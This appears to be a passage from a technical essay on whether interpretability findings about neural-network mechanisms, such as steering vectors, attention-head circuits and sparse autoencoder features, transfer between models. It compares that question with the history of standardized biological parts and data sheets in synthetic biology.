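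None of these studies traced a shared error to a shared mechanism. Kim and colleagues point to similar internal representations as a possible cause, but similar training data could also lead models with different mechanisms to the same wrong answer. The sorting networks are more direct evidence because they shared the same data and architecture and differed only in their starting weights. The single-stage networks failed on closely spaced numbers and the two-stage networks did not, which links the failure to the mechanism. A second single-stage network would therefore be a poor backup for the first on such lists, but an engineer who finds the failure in one single-stage network knows to test for it in the others.

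## Whether a mechanism keeps its behaviour in a new network

Measurements of a mechanism in one network are useful for another only if the mechanism behaves the same way in both. It may not, because its input comes from other parts of the network, and those parts differ between networks. Researchers have tested this by rebuilding a part from a description, moving a part between models, and checking whether one model uses the same part for different tasks.

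### Rebuilding a part from its description

The best-known attempt is the hand-made version of InceptionV1's curve detectors that *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes. The team set roughly 50,000 weights by rule, so that edges combined into lines and lines into curves. The hand-made neurons responded much like the learned ones to artificial curves of various radii and orientations, but they handled colour and texture less well.

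This match shows that the description can serve as a specification for how the neurons respond to such curves. It does not show that the rest of InceptionV1 would work as well with the hand-made neurons, because later layers may use details that the description leaves out. To find out, researchers have to put the rebuilt part back into the network and measure the network's output. McDougall and colleagues came close to this when they removed everything from a copy suppression head except the behaviour they had described. But neither experiment involved a second network, so both test characterization better than independence.

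### Moving a direction between models

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it answer in German. If a direction from one model has the same effect in another, the later layers of both models must use it in a similar way. This effect is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than a correlation between the two models' activations.

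Because the two activation spaces have different axes, researchers first need a map between them. The usual choice is

h_B ≈ P h_A + b

where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations on the same token. Researchers run the same text through both models and choose the matrix P and offset b that make the errors smallest. A steering vector v from model A then becomes Pv in model B.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted such maps between smaller and larger models of the same family, using 180,000 samples of web text. They tested how much the maps preserved by using them to join the early layers of one model to the later layers of a second. The prediction error was 8% to 39% higher than the second model's own. In all six combinations, the joined model did no better than the smaller model alone. The worst result came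 from joining Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. The joined model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 4%, compared with 9% for the 9B model alone.

Steering vectors did better, but only for some languages. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues computed a vector from the difference between activations on text in that language and on English text. They then tried to make Gemma 2 9B answer 163 prompts in the language, using either a vector from its own activations or one from the 2B model. These are some of the shares of answers in the right language:

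| Language | Model's own vector | Vector from the 2B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |

The borrowed vector worked on more than half of the prompts for six languages and on less than 5% for twelve, although the model's own vector also failed for five of those twelve. Transfer tended to work better for languages that are more common in web text, perhaps because the data used to fit the map included too little of the others. For French, the borrowed vector did far better than the model's own, which ought to be the upper limit, so the comparison is rough.

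Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) used less data in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitting their map on ten million tokens. On most of the multiple-choice tasks they tested, steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B shifted the 9B model's answers about as much as the 9B model's own vectors did. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) builds its map without running any text through the models, using the vectors that each model uses to score possible next tokens. In most cases, steering vectors from smaller Llama 3 models had similar effects in the 8B model.

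Closely related models may not need a map. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors that improve mathematical performance and swapped them directly between fine-tuned versions of the same model. Most of the vectors kept some of their benefit.

All of these transfers were between models in the same family. Bello and colleagues see differences in how models split text into tokens as a major obstacle to transfer between families. They also don't know whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion. They cite work by Oozeer and colleagues in which maps of this kind gave mixed or negative results.

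*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tested a wider range of model sizes. Its direction makes Qwen3-1.7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spend less of that reasoning on doubts about its own work. Vitenko built the direction from 35 points in a single solution and added it at paragraph breaks. At a strength of 1, the added vector is as long as the activation vector. To move the direction to three larger Qwen3 models, Vitenko fitted a map for each on about 46,700 pairs of activations.

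| Model | Strength | Tokens saved, 400 maths questions | Accuracy change, same questions | Accuracy change, competition problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B | 1.00 | 30% | −2.1 points | −7.0 points |
| 8B | 0.75 | 32% | −0.1 points | −3.2 points |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30% | −0.6 points | −5.4 points |
| 235B | 1.50 | 35% | −0.8 points | −5.6 points |

Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers longer, so the savings don't come from the maps. But the savings are similar partly because Vitenko tuned the strengths to produce similar savings on a separate set of questions.

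The losses on competition problems are more informative, because nobody tuned the strengths to match them. A data sheet based only on the smallest model would have carried a correct warning about hard problems for a model more than 100 times as large. It would not have given the right strength, though, and the wrong strength can cause serious problems. At a strength of 2, the largest model kept writing until it hit the token limit in 39% of attempts.

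### Features that match only after a rotation

For models that differ only in their seeds, McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, proposes a simpler map. On this account, the models have the same features, but each training run leaves the whole activation space rotated at random. McCann ran the same text through nine Pythia-70M models and found the rotation R that best lined up each of the others with the first. The distance of a rotation from the identity matrix I, which leaves everything in place, is given by

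‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr R

where d is the number of dimensions and tr R is the sum of R's diagonal entries. For a random rotation that sum is close to zero, so the distance should be about √(2d), which is 32.00 for Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions. The average was 31.99.

McCann then applied a sparse autoencoder from the first model to the others. In most layers, its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average activation. After the rotation, which took only one batch of text to fit, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

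However, an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without the same features being active. In a much smaller network that checks whether brackets match, McCann found that the autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation could therefore restore the score just by lining up the main directions of variation. In Pythia, the activations of individual features had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 across models after the rotation.

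Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Directions in separately trained dictionaries matched across seeds with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 before any rotation, whereas random rotations should leave the best matches at about 0.16. Perhaps all the dictionaries started from the same random values, a problem Paulo and Belrose found in a public collection. McCann also recommends rotating steering vectors before moving them, but tested them only unrotated.

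### Whether a part that needs an adapter is interchangeable

A part that needs an adapter can still be standard, since engineers routinely use adapters. But fitting the adapter should take less work than characterizing the part again, and it should not require knowing how the part will behave in its new host. The maps fitted on general text meet both conditions. One map serves every direction in a layer, so the fitting is done per host rather than per part. Vitenko's method only partly meets the second condition, because choosing the strength required trying the direction in each model.

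An adapter also has its own operating range. Besides the trouble with rarer languages, Chen and colleagues got weaker results when they steered chat models to follow formatting instructions. They suspect their map handled the markers in chat prompts badly because its training data did not include them. An engineer would therefore need a data sheet for the map as well as for the direction. Most of these maps also require activations from both models, so they cannot help predict what a network will contain before training.

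On this evidence, some directions are interchangeable within a family of models, if researchers fit a map between the models and then test the direction in the new one. Circuits are harder to transfer because researchers would have to convert both the inputs and the outputs of each attention head they moved, which they did not try in these experiments.

### Using the same heads for two tasks

A mechanism's surroundings also change within a single network when a different task activates different parts. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 medium. The first was the indirect-object task. The second lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. On this second task, the model always named one of the three colours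 but was right only 49.6% of the time.

Of the 32 attention heads identified as most important for the indirect-object task or the colour task, 25 (78%) were important for both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and mover heads copy a word to the output. The tasks differ mainly in what guides the mover heads. In the indirect-object task, inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name, while in the colour task three other heads direct them to the right object. The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over right and wrong colours and slightly hurt performance.

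Merullo and colleagues then tried to repair the colour circuit. They forced the three inhibition heads to attend only to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

The higher accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the inhibition heads should attend. The response of the mover heads is better evidence, since nobody had altered them. They attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from their role in the indirect-object circuit. The inhibition heads therefore affect the movers in the same way in both tasks. But without the repair, GPT-2 medium failed to name the right colour half the time, even though it contains the whole indirect-object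 circuit, so an engineer could not assume good performance from finding the circuit there.

It is unclear how far such reuse extends. Both tasks involve copying a word from earlier in the text, so it is unsurprising that they share the heads that copy. Merullo and colleagues note that a circuit for comparing years in GPT-2 small has essentially no overlap with the indirect-object circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming that a mechanism will or will not be reused in a new setting. The two tasks it compares both end in a yes or no, so any heads they share might only be handling the answer.

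### Self-repair and interference

Removing a part changes the input of every later part that reads its output. When the later parts make up for the loss, researchers call it self-repair. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers in GPT-2 small at once, backup name movers compensated, and the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names shrank by only 5%.

Self-repair does not always require a backup part. If someone removes an attention head that promotes "Mary", the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so a copy suppression head suppresses it less, which offsets part of the drop. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task to copy suppression.

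The measured effect of ablating a component depends on the network as well as the component. A small effect could mean that the component does little or that the network has a good substitute for it. McCann compared these effects across bracket-matching networks that had different seeds but the same input and output weights, and that gave nearly identical answers. After aligning the networks as closely as possible, McCann used the effects of removing each of ten components from one network to predict the effects in the others. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, so the predictions explained less than half of the variation. Imperfect alignment may account for some of the rest.

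Superposition undermines independence in a different way. Suppose two features have strengths a₁ and a₂, and the cosine similarity of their directions is c. A later part that reads the first feature along its own direction then gets

a₁ + c a₂

instead of a₁. A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of this interference. If 64 equally strong features are active along random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, the interference with any one of them is typically √(63/768), or 29% of its strength. Training probably finds better arrangements than random ones, and nonlinear layers can filter out some of the interference. But the features that overlap in one host may not overlap in another, so the same feature could suffer different errors in each.

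Chen and colleagues studied a direction that made an attention head in GPT-2 small attend to the first token of the text, where a head does little. In GPT-2 medium, the direction kept this role but also did the opposite, which they could not explain. Biologists call the equivalent problem in cells a context effect.

### From the parts to the whole network

Even if every part kept its behaviour, an engineer would still need a rule for working out what the parts do together. Transformers provide part of one. Each attention head and each block of neurons adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream. At the end of the network, this total is

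x = x₀ + Σ oᵢ

where x₀ represents the input token and each oᵢ is the output of one part. The model then rescales x and compares it with a vector for each possible next token to get that token's score. Once the scale is known, the score is exactly the sum of the parts' direct contributions. If one head adds 3 to the score for "Mary" and another subtracts 1, together they add 2.

This sum describes a run that has already happened. It does not predict what will happen if the input or a part changes, because each part's output depends on what earlier parts have added. Researchers can measure these dependencies with path patching, which Merullo and colleagues used to trace their circuits. They change one part, hold most later parts at their original values, and let only a chosen few respond. The results show how parts interact in an existing network on particular inputs.

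A small change to an activation changes the output by roughly the size of the change times the slope of the output at that point, and the effects of several small changes roughly add up. This approximation can fail when a whole part is removed, because that is a large change. When McCann used it to predict the effect of ablating each of Pythia-70M's six layers, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. Averaging the slope over many steps between the original activation and its replacement raised the correlation to 0.98. But this requires running the altered network at every step, so it saves little computation over measuring the effect directly.

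The repair of the colour circuit shows why effects on performance are hard to combine. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy from 49.6% to 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head raised it to 78.1%. Adding both gains to the original accuracy would give an impossible 110%. If each change corrected errors independently of the other, accuracy with both would be 92.0%, close to the actual 93.7%, but the separate results did not guarantee this match. The assumption of independence would probably fail for the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small, since removing the name movers does little harm only while the backups are there to replace them.

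In networks small enough to understand completely, there can be a rule for how mechanisms combine. In networks that do modular addition, for example, the scores from different frequencies add up, and McCracken and colleagues could derive how many frequencies a network needs. Nobody has a comparable rule for a language model, where the known circuits cover a few tasks and a single text may activate many of them at once. Like an aircraft builder working with composites, an engineer with a data sheet for every circuit in a language model would still have to test the whole model.

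## Standardized biological parts as a precedent

Synthetic biologists, who engineer new functions into living cells, have already tried to make standardized components from parts that nobody designed. Genes and the DNA that controls them recur across organisms, much as circuits recur across neural networks. Synthetic biologists planned to collect these parts, measure them and combine them as engineers combine transistors.

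### The registry and the data sheet

To make a protein, a cell first copies a gene into messenger RNA (mRNA), using an enzyme called RNA polymerase. Ribosomes then read the mRNA and build the protein. DNA near the gene controls how much protein the cell makes. RNA polymerase starts copying at a stretch of DNA called the promoter, and ribosomes attach to the mRNA at a ribosome binding site.

The Registry of Standard Biological Parts, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, stores genes, promoters and binding sites as separate parts. Many follow a standard called BioBrick, which gives every part the same short sequences at its ends. Joining two parts makes a longer part with those same ends, so builders can keep adding parts in the same way.

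Standardization made parts easy to join but not predictable. Kwok (2010) reported in *Five hard truths for synthetic biology* that the registry had more than 5,000 parts but did not guarantee their quality. Undergraduates had submitted most of them for an annual competition, and many students had no time to test them thoroughly. An engineer interviewed in Katsnelson's *Standardize What?* said that only a fraction of the parts were marked as working.

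*Refinement and standardization of synthetic biological parts and devices* (Canton, Labno and Endy, 2008) proposed describing biological devices the way engineers describe other components. The paper's example was a receiver, made from five registry parts, that detects a molecule certain bacteria use to sense how crowded they are. Its output is a flow of polymerases along the DNA, which many other devices can take as their input.

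The data sheet, *BBa_F2620 3OC6HSL PoPS Receiver* (Canton and Labno, 2008), gives the output as

P = P_max · sⁿ / (Kⁿ + sⁿ)

where s is the concentration of the molecule, P_max is 6.6 polymerases per second per cell, K is 1.5 nanomolar and n is 1.6. The output is half its maximum when s = K, and about 95% of its maximum at 10 nanomolar.

The sheet also covers the receiver's response time (under a minute), its response to seven similar molecules, how much of the cell's resources it uses and how many cell doublings it keeps working for. The measurements come from one strain of the bacterium *E. coli* in one growth medium at 37°C. The sheet lists two other strains as compatible but gives no measurements for them. It therefore describes the receiver well under one set of conditions but provides little evidence that the receiver behaves the same way in other hosts.

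To measure the receiver, the team attached it to a reporter, a device that makes a green fluorescent protein. Canton's doctoral thesis, *Engineering the interface between cellular chassis and synthetic biological systems* (2008), describes how the combined device failed. When the signal was strong, more than half the cells had stopped working within 74 doublings. Some cells had lost the DNA between two similar stretches, each 143 letters long, in the combined device. According to Canton and Labno (2004), in *Part:BBa_F2620:Stability/Mutant*, these mutants took over the culture because they grew faster, presumably because they no longer used resources to make the fluorescent protein. Combining the two devices caused the failure, so testing each one alone could have missed it.

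Canton also compared the receiver with earlier devices based on the same natural system. In two studies, the concentration at which the device switched on differed from the rest by a factor of 100 or more, probably because the builders had taken the gene for the sensor protein from different bacteria. The two versions of the protein differed in 25% of their amino acids. They had the same name and function, but measurements of one did not reliably predict the behavior of the other. Researchers take a similar risk when they label heads in two networks "induction heads" because both pass the same attention test.

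### Why parts behave differently in combination

Cardinale and Arkin (2012), in *Contextualizing context for synthetic biology*, sort the surroundings that can change a part's behaviour into three kinds.

Compositional context is the effect of the other engineered parts. Suppose a cell makes molecule A at rate p. Each molecule of A turns into B at rate b or C at rate c, or breaks down at rate d. Once the levels settle, the cell makes B at the rate

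pb / (b + c + d)

Suppose A turns into B, C and D at rates b, c and d. If the three rates are equal, a third of A becomes B. If an engineer then doubles c, only a quarter of A becomes B, even though the part that makes B has not changed.

Host context is the effect of the cell on how a part behaves. Cardinale and Arkin describe a logic circuit that failed in five of seven *E. coli* strains because its input promoters interacted with the bacterium's own regulatory proteins. The circuit worked as designed after its builders replaced one of these promoters with a foreign one.

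Environmental context includes temperature, acidity and nutrients. One promoter worked in only one of two growth media in one strain of *E. coli*, but in both media in a second strain. An operating range measured in one host may therefore be wrong for another, so engineers cannot always test the range and independence premises separately.

Because of these effects, one number is not enough to describe a part's strength. *Quantitative estimation of activity and quality for collections of functional genetic elements* (Mutalik, Guimarães and colleagues, 2013) gives each part a second score, called its quality, for how much its activity varies between contexts. Data sheets for attention heads could include the same kind of score.

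Synthetic biologists ask which properties a part needs in order to behave predictably everywhere. The philosopher Stephan Güttinger argues in *Creating parts that allow for rational design* (2013) that focusing on parts and their properties cannot solve the problem of context-sensitivity, and that biologists may have to abandon both notions to understand how independence from context is possible. Güttinger proposes studying a capacity together with its "condition space", building on the work of Robert Cummins, who explains what a system can do by breaking that ability down into simpler ones. In practice, an engineer would presumably start with something the system does, such as making a protein at a certain rate, and work out which conditions it depends on, both inside and outside the supposed part.

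The same ribosome binding site can work well in front of one gene and not at all in front of another. Because its strength depends partly on context, it is appealing to describe the site together with the conditions under which it works, although a sufficiently detailed data sheet for the site alone would list many of the same conditions. In practice, engineers who take the context-based view respond to a failure by looking for the missing condition before they look for a better part.

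### What made parts more predictable

One remedy is to insulate parts from each other. Cardinale and Arkin describe an attempt to place several RNA control elements in a row. The elements interfered with each other even with spacers of 100 to 1,000 letters between them. Inserting pieces of RNA that cut themselves stopped the interference by physically separating the elements.

Canton tried to insulate engineered devices from the host by giving *E. coli* an extra type of polymerase and extra ribosomes that only the devices would use. These produced substantial amounts of a test protein. But the device and the cell still shared energy and raw materials, and making the extra ribosomes slowed the cells' growth.

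The clearest improvement came from changing how a ribosome binding site meets its gene. mRNA folds up on itself, and the folds can block ribosomes. Because the folding depends partly on the gene's own sequence, a site's strength changes with the gene. Mutalik, Guimarães and colleagues (2013), in *Precise and reliable gene expression via standard transcription and translation initiation elements*, solved much of this problem with a layout common in natural genomes:

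1. They placed a very short gene, with its own binding site, in front of the gene they wanted to express.
2. They put the binding site for the main gene inside the short one, and made the end of the short gene overlap the start of the main gene by one letter.
3. Ribosomes reading the short gene pull the folds apart, which exposes the second binding site. They can then start again on the main gene.

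The researchers combined 22 binding sites with 14 test genes in the old layout and the new one. In the old layout, one site produced 142 times as much protein from one gene as from another. With the same core sequence in the new layout, the difference between genes was about 1.5-fold. Particular pairings of site and gene accounted for 16% of the variation in protein levels in the old layout and 1.5% in the new one.

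They then added 14 promoters with a standard starting point. With these parts, an engineer has about a 93% chance of getting within a factor of two of a target level, compared with about 47% for the best earlier design tool. The gain is larger in systems with many genes. If errors are independent, all the genes in a ten-gene system will be within a factor of two of their targets about 48% of the time with the new parts, compared with about once in 1,900 attempts with the earlier tool.

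The 93% figure applies to expression levels relative to what is normal for each gene, not to absolute amounts of protein. The tests were also narrow, since most of the genes were fluorescent protein genes with a different starting sequence, and the researchers used mainly one strain and one medium. In 2024, *Automated characterization and analysis of expression compatibility between regulatory sequences and metabolic genes in Escherichia coli* still described results with new genes as often very different from expectations. It cites an earlier case in which two very similar red fluorescent proteins differed up to 530-fold in brightness under the same control sequences.

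The improvement partly supports Güttinger, since the same core sequences were reliable in only one of the two layouts. But Mutalik and colleagues produced parts that other people can reuse, which is a good reason not to give up on parts altogether.

### How cells and networks differ

| | Cells | Neural networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying a host | Cells divide, but some copies mutate | Copies are exact |
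| Observing it | Biologists measure a few quantities, often indirectly | Researchers can record every activation |
| Editing it | Edits take laboratory work and can harm the cell | Researchers can change any number and change it back |
| Identifying a part | Biologists can read its DNA | Researchers have to test what it does |
| Moving a part | Nearly all cells read the same genetic code | Separately trained networks share no coordinates |
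| How the part got there | An engineer usually inserted it | It formed during training |

The first three differences make context effects much easier to study in networks. Cardinale and Arkin mention two promoters that failed as a pair for reasons nobody had established. In a network, a researcher can run the same input with and without a neighbouring part and record everything that changes. Researchers could therefore test a mechanism in far more contexts than the roughly 1,200 combinations of parts that Mutalik and colleagues tested. But complete access does not guarantee a single explanation, since many different accounts fit one tiny XOR network perfectly.

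A network's weights also stay fixed while people use it, so nothing like the faster-growing mutants can take over. The nearest equivalent is further training, which can change or remove a mechanism if that improves the score. A mechanism's data sheet could therefore list how much further training it can undergo and still pass its tests, instead of the number of cell doublings.

Parts are easier to move between cells than between neural networks. Organisms share ancestry and a common genetic code, so a DNA sequence usually specifies the same protein in a new cell, even if the cell makes too much or too little of it. An attention head's weights are unusable in a separately trained network until someone converts the head's inputs and outputs. Fine-tuned versions of one base model are an exception because they start with the same coordinates, and in this respect they resemble strains of one species.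 But the circuit that failed in five of seven *E. coli* strains shows that parts need testing even when they are moved between close relatives.

The failure rates in cells do not carry over directly to neural networks, because most of them concern parts that engineers put into a foreign host. Cardinale and Arkin note that biologists tend to assume evolution has fitted a cell's own processes to their surroundings, an advantage that inserted parts lack. Training also fits a mechanism to its host network. Experience with inserted genes may therefore overstate how often a mechanism will fail in the network that formed it, and is more relevant to steering vectors moved between models. The same fitting could make each network's version slightly different, which would weaken predictions from one network to another.

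Parts of a neural network also compete, though not for a limited supply of ribosomes as biological parts do. An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so attending more to one position means attending less to others. A transformer also rescales the sum of its parts' outputs, so a large output from one part can shrink the contributions of the rest. Self-repair, in which other parts can compensate when one is removed, is a further complication.

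The 93% reliability does not carry over to neural networks either, because people achieved it by redesigning the parts to fit together. With ordinary parts, green fluorescence explained only 44% of the variation in red fluorescence under the same control sequences, compared with 90% for the redesigned parts. Recurring mechanisms in networks are more like the ordinary parts, because nobody has standardized the connections between them.

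However, the method behind the 93% figure would work for neural networks. Mutalik and colleagues tested every promoter with every binding site on two genes and found that the parts' individual strengths explained 98% of the variation in protein levels. Researchers could similarly measure several types of attention head across many tasks and host networks, then calculate how much of the variation in their effects depends on the type of head, the task, and the host. An engineer could rely on a data sheet for a type of head if the type explained nearly all of the variation, but would have to measure the head again in each new network if the host explained most of it.
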